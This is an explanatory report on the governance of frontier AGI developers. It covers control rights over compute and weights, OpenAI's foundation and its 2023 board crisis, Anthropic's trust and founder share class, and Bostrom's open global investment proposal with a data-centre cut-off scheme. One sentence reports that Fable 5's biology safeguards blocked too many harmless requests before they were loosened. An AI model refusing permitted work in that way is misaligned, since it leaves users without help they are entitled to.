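# Centralised and decentralised development of AGI: who holds control, and what public ownership changes

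## What can be controlled in an AI project, and by whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most human intellectual work at least as well as people do. The organisations closest to building it are the frontier developers, whose AI models are among the most capable yet trained. In the United States they include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI, which belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. No state owns any of them. Many people want a government, a group of governments or the public to have a larger part in this work, but their proposals differ considerably in what would change hands.

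Compute and weights are the two things in an AI project that are scarce enough to be worth competing for. Compute is the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run AI models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, which training adjusts until the model performs well enough. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model and alter it. Developers need compute both for research and training and for answering users. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between these two uses in 2025, according to estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry.

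### One model, from training to release

Control over an AI project consists of six powers, or control rights: to order training, to hold the weights, to set the model's behaviour, to grant access to it, to stop it, and to appoint the people who decide these things. Different people or organisations can hold these rights, as the history of one Anthropic model shows.

Before Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, someone at the company ordered its training and assigned it chips and staff that other work could have used. Carrying out that order depended on outsiders, because Anthropic buys almost all its compute from cloud companies, mainly Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A supplier could delay a training run by declining to extend its contract, even with no vote at Anthropic.

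After training the model, Anthropic kept the weights to itself. Its customers send requests to the model and receive answers, but never get a copy. Anthropic's custody is not quite complete, since the model runs on machines owned by cloud companies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, found that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. A model whose weights have been published is called an open-weight model.

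Anthropic then decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, giving the model's large increase in capabilities as the reason. Because the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, the company offered it to Project Glasswing, a consortium for defensive work. Anthropic alone chose the members, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

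Later in 2026 the company released two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, built on the same base model. OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Fable 5 has conservative safeguards and is open to the general public, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those restrictions, for example in cybersecurity, and is available only to selected partners. Anthropic made two products from one set of weights by deciding separately how each would behave and who could use it. It can also change a model's behaviour after release, and has since loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, which had been blocking too many harmless requests.

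Stopping a system can mean ending a training run, shutting down running copies or cutting off users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page has a notice that access to Fable 5 "has been restored", so access had lapsed for a time. A developer that has kept its weights private can stop a system in all three ways, but one that has published them can only shut down its own copies.

The last power is to appoint and dismiss the people who run the project. In an ordinary company the shareholders elect a board, the board hires and dismisses the chief executive, and the chief executive makes the other decisions or delegates them. Whoever can replace the board can therefore eventually change any other decision, except those that can't be undone, such as publishing a model's weights.

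### Money without control, and control without money

Shareholders normally expect a share of a company's profits, which economists call cash-flow rights, and some say in how the company is run. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986), the classic account of the second right, starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer, then wants another print run because the book sells better than expected. If the contract doesn't cover a second run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart call this power the residual right of control, which is the right to decide every use of an asset that the owner has not signed away and that the law has not taken away. A developer that rents chips is in the publisher's position. If it suddenly needs twice as many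 and its contract doesn't provide for that, the cloud company decides whether to supply them.

The residual right is worth money even when both sides want the same outcome. If another print run would be profitable, the printer and publisher will probably agree to one, but a printer who owns the press can refuse and will therefore get a better price. Control also has a drawback in Grossman and Hart's model. When one firm buys another, the bought firm's manager has less reason to put effort into the business, because the manager no longer has the last word and the buyer cannot credibly promise to interfere only when that would help. Grossman and Hart had private mergers in mind, but the same reasoning seems to apply to nationalisation, the transfer of a private company or its assets to the state.

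Some definitions of ownership come close to equating it with control and treat payment as a separate matter. In law and everyday speech, a person who holds shares without votes still counts as an owner. Suppose that a developer pays out $1 billion in profit. A sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund that a state owns on behalf of its people, holds 40 percent of the shares, none with votes. The founder holds 5 percent, which are the only voting shares. The fund receives $400 million and the founder $50 million, but only the founder can decide whether the company trains a larger model. Giving the fund votes might not help it much. If it had 40 percent of the votes and a single holder had the other 60, that holder could outvote it every time.

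A golden share is a single share or small stake with special powers, such as a veto over the sale of the company. It brings in almost no money, but nobody can take the actions it covers without the holder's consent. The veto applies only to decisions named in advance, and the board keeps the right to decide everything else.

### What "centralised" can mean

Development is centralised when control rights lie with one body or very few, and decentralised when they are spread over many independent bodies. In debates about AGI the word "centralised" often runs together three questions: how many projects there are, how many independent parties must agree to a decision, and whether the holders of control are public or private. ("Public" here refers to a state, a group of states or a public fund. A company whose shares trade on a stock exchange is still private.)

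The number of projects, the number of parties who decide, and whether the owner is public or private can vary independently. If a country has one AGI laboratory and a single minister runs it, there is one project, one decision-maker and a public owner. If ten governments take over the laboratory and require seven votes for each large training run, there is still one publicly owned project, but no government can act alone. If the minister instead sells the laboratory to a founder who keeps all the votes, only the ownership changes, from public to private. The United States today has several projects, all private and each with its own management. If a state bought them all, kept them as separate companies and appointed every board, there would be several projects but one party with the final say over all of them.

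Whether anyone can stop decentralised AI development depends on how power is divided. Ten independent developers must all choose to stop, because even one that continues would defeat the purpose. In a single project where ten parties must approve each step, any one of them can halt the work by refusing. If all ten must instead approve a halt, any one of them can keep the project going. With open-weight models, anyone who has the compute can run a copy without permission.

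### When control is real

A formal right to control an AI project can be useless in practice. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that control exists where identifiable people or institutions can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent, interrupt or constrain the action while that can still change the outcome. They must also have to answer for failing to do so. The ability to warn, audit, publish a report or recommend a halt is not enough. The paper also distinguishes technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor and stop the system, from institutional control, which is whether particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should.

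By this standard, an inspector who reads the test results but cannot delay a release has no control, and neither does a board that first hears of a dangerous model after its launch. Power over an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights, is useful only if someone can exercise it beforehand.

The definition from Rosenbacke and colleagues requires that whoever holds power also answers to someone. A founder who can shut down any system within the hour but answers to nobody has control in Grossman and Hart's sense but does not meet this definition. Considering power and answerability separately helps when judging a proposal, because a reform can make the current decision-makers more answerable without moving any power, or move power to a body that answers to nobody.

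### Who has the compute

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, so the distribution of compute limits who could run a project. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which has the newest estimates by country, estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together have the remaining 18 percent, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), which dates the figures to the end of June 2026. The American share is rising, and was 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026).

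Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent.

That 5 percent and the 10 percent above come from different counts. The 5 percent covers chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled ones. The 10 percent counts chips by destination, mainly using customs records, up to mid-2026. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at around 5 percent by computing power but 11.5 percent by electric power, because Chinese chips need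 more electricity for the same work. The forecast puts Europe at roughly 5 percent.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that these ownership figures count a rented chip as the cloud company's, and that "China" means companies based there, whether or not the state owns them. Developers often don't own the chips they use. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 in millions of H100-equivalents, which express other chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power.

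| Developer | Compute used (90% range) | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 (1.0–2.5) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) | Google, Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 (0.6–1.6) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 (0.6–0.7) | SpaceX |

The five developers' totals add up to about 6.1 million. Google holds around 5 million, a quarter of the world total, which implies that the five used about 30 percent of the world total. Epoch AI likewise concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Much of the rest runs advertising, recommendations and other companies' software, so its owners could redirect a lot of capacity to frontier training. Google also both supplies Anthropic and competes with it.

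A country's share is also a poor guide to its government's power. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compare where AI supply-chain firms have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Swiss firms occupy nine positions in the chain, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese firms occupy one, while Vietnam hosts four. They point out that neither hosting a firm's headquarters nor hosting its work establishes government control by itself.

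### The main positions

Some people would leave frontier AI to competing private companies, under general law and whatever safety rules legislatures add. They think competition keeps any one company from becoming too powerful. One version would sell shares in a developer to investors worldwide.

Others would keep the companies and give the public a stake in them, through a sovereign wealth fund or a direct state shareholding. Some mainly want the public to receive part of the profits, and some also want it to have votes or board seats.

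A government can also extend its control over private developers through contracts, rules and pressure, without buying them. This is called soft nationalisation. Its supporters see it as a way to protect national security while the companies continue the work.

Supporters of a single state-run project for frontier development expect it to improve security and reduce racing between companies, while opponents fear putting so much power in one place.

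Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that middle-sized powers should develop advanced AI jointly. They write that states without their own frontier models must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese systems or be weakened by doing without them. They compare a partnership with importing closed models, adopting open ones and backing national champions, and consider partnership the only affordable way to both reach the frontier and retain sovereignty.

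Another group wants to spread the means of development more widely. Its proposals include public computing centres, publicly built models, open-weight releases and training runs that many chip owners carry out together.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It proposes dividing power among all four, with checks and balances modelled on constitutional government.

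## OpenAI and Anthropic: control by a foundation, a trust and founders

In most companies, investors choose the board. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep their investors from deciding how to use the technology. OpenAI put a charity in charge of its business. Anthropic let a trust choose most of its directors, and in 2026 it gave its founders a majority in nearly every other vote. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) find the same conflict in both companies. Each takes billions from investors who want profit, then lets a self-appointed group, whom Fried and Reiter call "mission guardians", decide how much profit to give up so that AI benefits humanity.

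### How a charity came to control a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory whose founders included Sam Altman and Elon Musk. As a charity, it had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duty to its stated purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Donations couldn't pay for the compute that large models needed, so in 2019 the charity set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return. Microsoft became the largest investor but had no seat on the charity's board, which kept control of the subsidiary.

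Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that nobody would have designed OpenAI's structure from scratch. OpenAI chose to start as a non-profit, then accepted whatever arrangements its need for funds allowed. Investors got cash-flow rights but no vote. The directors could replace the chief executive at any time, although they had put no money into the business and did not have to own any of it.

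### Five days in November 2023

By late 2023 the charity's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, came from outside.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned that evening. Microsoft heard the news only shortly before the public did.

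Investors and senior staff spent Saturday pressing the directors to take Altman back. On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and that night the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. On Monday, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened in a letter to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's decision.

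Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo.

The board's legal right to dismiss Altman was never seriously in doubt, and no court or shareholder overruled it. Reversing the dismissal required the directors' agreement, but they couldn't keep the company going after dismissing him. Much of OpenAI's value lay in what its employees knew, and they could resign. Microsoft made that threat believable because it had jobs to offer, compute for them to use and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Staff also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the business at about $86 billion, and a mass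 resignation would probably have ended the sale. That financial motive is hard to separate from loyalty to Altman or anger at directors who explained so little.

The directors' reasons are still in dispute. Gioino writes that they reportedly acted partly on safety concerns, whereas an independent review that Stokel-Walker cites attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. These five days tested whether a board can replace a chief executive whom staff and investors want to keep. A board's other powers depend on this one, because a chief executive who can't be dismissed can ignore its instructions. If the review is right, though, the five days didn't test whether a board can stop a dangerous model.

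Fried is harsher, concluding that the directors' attempt to increase safety probably reduced it. They thought Altman could not be trusted to run OpenAI safely, and they lost their own seats by acting on that belief. Several of the researchers most concerned about safety left later.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

Under pressure to raise more money, OpenAI spent much of the next two years trying to give investors ordinary shares. It could do so only if the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, did not object. Both supervise charities, and control of OpenAI was among the most valuable assets any charity owned. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, says earlier proposals would have left the charity mainly handing out grants, with little say over the business.

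The version that went through, in October 2025, turned the business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. Directors of this kind of company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent or so. Stokel-Walker gives the same figure for the foundation's stake in November 2026. OpenAI has offered 5 percent of its shares to the state.

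Those percentages determine who gets the profits but not who runs the company. On the original stakes, a $1 billion profit distribution would give Microsoft about $270 million and the foundation about $260 million. But the foundation alone appoints and removes every director of OpenAI Group.

Delaware's attorney general issued a "statement of no objection", and California's, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that the state would not oppose the plan in court. Both had obtained conditions first. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) allows the company's directors to consider only its mission on safety and security questions, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. It also restricts charter changes that would disproportionately harm the foundation's special class of stock.

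Under a second condition, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures, up to halting a release, even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee's chair and at least one other foundation director must, within a year, be people who don't sit on the company's board. The foundation also gets access to the company's models, tools and employees, without which the committee would have little basis for halting a release.

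The foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before accepting any restriction of its governance rights, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, and they reserved the right to go to court over disputes about the conditions. Neither state owns a share in OpenAI, but they did more than any shareholder to keep control with the charity, using ordinary powers that states have held over charities for generations.

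The foundation's independence from the company is doubtful. Nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who can dismiss the company's directors are mostly those directors themselves. Two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, a month before the deadline, and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Fried told Gioino that Altman had picked the current board and that its members are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is arguably such evidence, but it failed, and most of the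 directors who attempted it have left.

Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, asked a federal court to undo the shift away from the original charity. A jury rejected the $150 billion lawsuit on 18 May 2026, which left the new structure in place (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Selling shares to the public may put more strain on that structure. In June 2026, Axios expected OpenAI to publish its own filing before Anthropic priced its shares (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). If investors value OpenAI less because of the foundation's powers, Fried would not be surprised if the company went back to the attorneys general to ask them to loosen the 2025 agreement.

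### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and could choose its structure before they needed tens of billions of dollars. Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. On paper, this duty is looser than the one OpenAI's directors have on safety questions, where they must disregard shareholders' interests.

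The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body with seats for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. It holds Class T stock, which carries no right to profits and is mainly used to elect directors. The trust acquired this power in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. It now has four of the seven board seats.

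Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees have since elected their own successors for one-year terms. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, is also a trustee. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The fifth seat was vacant when the company filed to go public.

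The trust can also lose its majority on the board if it is slow to fill a seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), examines the company's charter as it stood on 7 October 2026. One of the trust's four board seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Shareholders had elected the other three: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Daniela Amodei, its president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The charter let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split the board along those lines.

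Trustees also receive advance notice of certain major steps, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares, which presumably gives them time to act through the directors they choose. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), in the Swiss magazine Bilanz, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. However, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the company's own filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be right only if the trust stops decisions indirectly, by choosing directors who will block them.

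### The founders' share

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Two months earlier, it had asked its shareholders to approve voting control for the seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The result appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. The filing sets out five classes of stock.

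| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1 percent of general shareholder votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
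| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The 50.1 percent covers almost everything shareholders decide, including the three board seats the trust doesn't fill. Issuing more shares cannot dilute it. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally can't affect the outcome of any shareholder vote.

Most founders who keep control of a listed company do so through shares that carry extra votes, so their power shrinks as they sell or give shares away. Anthropic's Class F share separates the founders' voting power from the number of shares they own. Each of the seven founders holds about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that the 846.8 million shares Anthropic put into a fund for public benefit are about 5 percent of the company, so the founders together own roughly 10 percent. All of them have pledged to give away 80 percent of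 their equity, which would leave them with around 2 percent of the profits and the same 50.1 percent of the vote.

A majority of the founders must agree on how to use the Class F share. Otherwise, its votes split in the same proportions as the votes of Class A holders. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Four of the seven could therefore leave without ending the arrangement, and control would then be more concentrated, because two founders would make a majority instead of four.

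When the founders' share lapses, Class A holders will decide general votes and fill the other three board seats, while the trust, whose own share has no expiry date, will keep its board majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Opposition to the trust would be less organised, because thousands of scattered shareholders find it harder to coordinate than seven founders who work together.

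Until then, the trust's weak point is the people who can change its powers. Before the listing, the charter allowed the trust's special stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholder consented. But Fried told Gioino in June that a supermajority of investors could also end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Because loops found no such rule in the charter, the rule was presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

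The filing changed who could overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the founders and employees to do so together. Investors other than the founders now have at most 49.9 percent of the general vote, so they could not reach a majority of it on their own, let alone a supermajority. Stokel-Walker calls changes to the structure very difficult because several parties must agree to them. That offers some protection, but the founders and employees work in the same company every day, and the trust is supposed to check their decisions.

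Investors accepted these terms readily. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. On the second day of trading, the shares closed at $88.91, above the offer price of $83. Google invested about $10 billion and the chip company Broadcom about $1 billion. Both also supply Anthropic with computing equipment or capacity, so any influence they have comes more from contracts than from shares. Google's purchase also reduced the financing Anthropic could later request from it, from $20 billion to $10 billion.

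### Stopping the release of a profitable model

Suppose each company has finished a model that should earn billions of dollars. Each model has passed the company's own safety tests, but some people who studied the results want to hold it back.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough. The foundation's safety committee can still halt a model that has passed its tests and been approved. The directors of OpenAI Group could also instruct Altman to stop, and if the issue was safety or security, they would have to disregard the lost revenue. It is less clear that this rule would apply if the worry was that the model would put many people out of work, and shareholders' interests might then count.

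Altman could object to a halt but has no formal right to override Kolter's committee. Microsoft and the other shareholders can't replace anyone on either board. The committee's main weakness is that it is part of the foundation, and a board can normally change the membership of its own committees. Most of the foundation's directors are also directors of the company, which would lose revenue from a halt. If they replaced the committee's members, the attorneys general could go to court over a breach of the conditions, but the company could release the model months before a ruling. Employees and investors could also put pressure on the board, as they did in 2023.

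Anthropic has no equivalent committee with a written right to halt a release. Dario Amodei and the other managers would decide, under the board's supervision. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the prospectus did not explicitly require managers to defer to the board on such a question. A board can still instruct a chief executive and dismiss one who refuses. If the trust has filled all four of its seats and its directors agree, they have the votes to do this, unless the decision requires more than a simple majority of the board.

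The trustees can't order a halt. They could replace a director who wouldn't vote for one, but that is slower, and they would first have to know about the model. They receive notice when capable models are transferred to someone else, but a release only lets customers send requests to the model. The trustees would probably have to rely on their own directors to tell them about a disputed release in time.

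The founders' 50.1 percent gives them no direct vote on a release either, because shareholders don't vote on products. They would influence the decision as managers, and Dario and Daniela Amodei also as directors. If the trust's directors ordered a halt that the founders thought disastrous, the founders could turn to the employees and try to overrule the trust. Public shareholders could sell, complain or sue. Amazon and Google could make a model harder to run by withholding computing capacity, and a government can also apply pressure, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over military use.

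Anthropic's managers have shown they will hold a model back, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview. But nothing suggests the trust had to force them, so the episode is little evidence of what would happen if managers wanted to go ahead and the trust's directors did not. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic, in its filing, treats slowing frontier development as something for the whole industry to do together and describes using AI to improve AI as essential to keeping up with rivals. Directors who wanted to stop a model on their own would go against the company's published view of what it needs to do to survive.

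OpenAI has the clearer legal power to stop a release, while Anthropic has the more independent appointing body. OpenAI's foundation can dismiss every company director, but its own board consists mostly of those same people. Anthropic's trustees sit outside the company, but their only power is choosing directors, so they depend on those directors to act.

### Arguments over the design

Supporters of these structures argue that an ordinary board that gave up billions of dollars in revenue for the public's sake would risk losing its seats at the next shareholders' meeting. Activist investors could also buy shares and demand a release, or a rival could buy the whole company. A foundation or trust that elects most of the board removes those threats, and a founders' share makes a hostile takeover nearly impossible. Frazier calls Anthropic's arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance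 experiments we've seen", but describes its reliance on five trustees as a gamble on their character.

Founder control is also common, and investors have done well under it. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years of trading, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control made the companies successful, because founders who can insist on such terms tend to be those whose companies investors already want to own. High returns don't measure safety either, since a founder with secure control can use it to release a model early as easily as to withhold one.

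Fried and Reiter base their main objection on the case of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who chose their own successors, could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli licensee. Unilever then faced boycotts and lawsuits, several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in it, and its market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had wanted to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

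The parallel with OpenAI in 2023 is close. In both cases, guardians with a valid legal power used it abruptly against the funders and ended up further from their goal than before. But two failures are a small sample, and neither involved a product that might have killed anyone. Staff who revolted over the removal of a popular chief executive might react differently to evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon, and some might ask for a halt themselves.

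Fried considered Anthropic's design workable because investors could end the trust. Trustees who can lose their position will avoid provoking a crisis, push the company somewhat in their preferred direction and back off when resistance is strong. That is sensible if the aim is to prevent another Ben & Jerry's, since trustees whom nobody can remove may wreck the company. But it is a serious defect if the aim is to stop a dangerous and very profitable model, because resistance will be strongest when the trustees most need to hold firm, and trustees whom the company can remove may never do anything it dislikes.

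Since the listing, the power to remove Anthropic's guardians appears to lie with the founders and employees instead of outside investors. The founders may be less tempted than a pension fund to sacrifice safety for revenue, because they have pledged away most of their wealth in the company and have talked about catastrophic risk for years. But they also believe that the company must stay at the frontier and, because they run it, would be judging their own decisions.

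Secrecy makes these controls harder to assess. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Anthropic's governance as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and argues that fundraising and competition drive decisions more than formal safeguards do. Aprill similarly complains that OpenAI does not have to publish much about its governance. Outsiders could not tell a committee that quietly persuaded managers to delay a model from one that never raised an objection.

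Other founders have not copied either design. Sutskever and Murati both left OpenAI to start AI companies, and Fried and Reiter note that neither founder gave a body of guardians power over investors. Fried thinks somebody might try such a structure again if Anthropic's works for 10 or 15 years.

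## Open global investment: shares for sale to the whole world

Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, members of the public have been able to buy shares in it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes basing AGI governance on share sales like this. One or more companies would develop AGI, and investors from every country could buy their shares. The government of the country where a company is based, the host state, would set the rules, but legal obstacles would make it hard for that government to seize the company. The arrangement is meant for the years before AI far surpasses human ability, after which Bostrom expects governance to need a more basic rethink.

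### The proposal

The fullest version has a single American company, "AGI Corp", whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Private investors, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds could buy them. Governments that the United States considers rivals could buy them too, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Ideally, charities that aim to benefit humanity would also own a significant stake. The board would meet more often than is usual at a large company and have its own means of checking on management.

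The company could issue three classes of shares, all with a right to profits but carrying 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. Anyone in the world could buy the one-vote shares. The company could reserve the other two classes for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and allot the 1,000-vote shares to founders and other "key parties".

Bostrom borrows some protections against seizure from oil and mining companies that work in unstable countries. The AGI company could hold intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries and keep abroad its data centres and even copies of the weights. Leaders of the host state would pledge not to nationalise it, ideally in laws and treaties.

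A more radical protection would let other countries switch off data centres in the United States. Each country in a group, whether or not it owned shares, would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages. The data centres would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the machines.

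### One company or several

Governments could keep AGI Corp well ahead by subsidising it, restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips and letting it buy those competitors without antitrust action. They could also require a licence for frontier development and issue only one. None of this would happen in the many-company version, where several developers would compete and investors could spread their money among them.

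Bostrom doesn't choose between the versions, because the choice depends on what AGI turns out to be like. If it resembles earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. But if a developer might need to stop for months to make a dangerous system safe, close competitors make it harder to stop, and one of them may sell whatever the developer holds back.

The many-company version is close to how the industry already works. When Bostrom was writing in mid-2025, the companies that owned Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory were already publicly traded, though a few people held the controlling stakes. Bostrom expected developers' funding needs to rise into the hundreds of billions of dollars, more than private investors could supply. *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $265.6 billion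 in fixed computing payments, which fits that expectation.

The largest part of Bostrom's model not yet in place is the guarantee to foreign investors. An American government committee can still block a foreign investor from buying a large stake, or allow the purchase but limit the investor's voting rights. In its purest form, the model would admit even investors from sanctioned countries.

### Who could decide what

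Managers would still order training, hold the weights and decide what to sell, under a board that shareholders elect. The host state could forbid a release, halt work on more advanced models until they met safety standards, and insist on vetting staff. It would give up the option to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom describes this as a kind of dual veto, since a project would need the consent of both the company and the government.

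Other governments would have less direct ways to influence the company. They could vote their shares, regulate what the company sells in their own countries and put diplomatic pressure on the host. If the host broke its promises, they could seize any of the company's data centres on their territory. Citizens could lobby their governments, refuse to buy the company's products or work for it, and buy shares if they could afford them.

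Only the company and the host state could directly stop a training run, unless foreign governments had the cut-off keys. Shareholders who wanted it stopped would have to win enough votes to change the board, which is slow.

### The fairness comparison

Bostrom points out that an American government project would leave out 95.8 percent of humanity, even though it may sound more representative than a company. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

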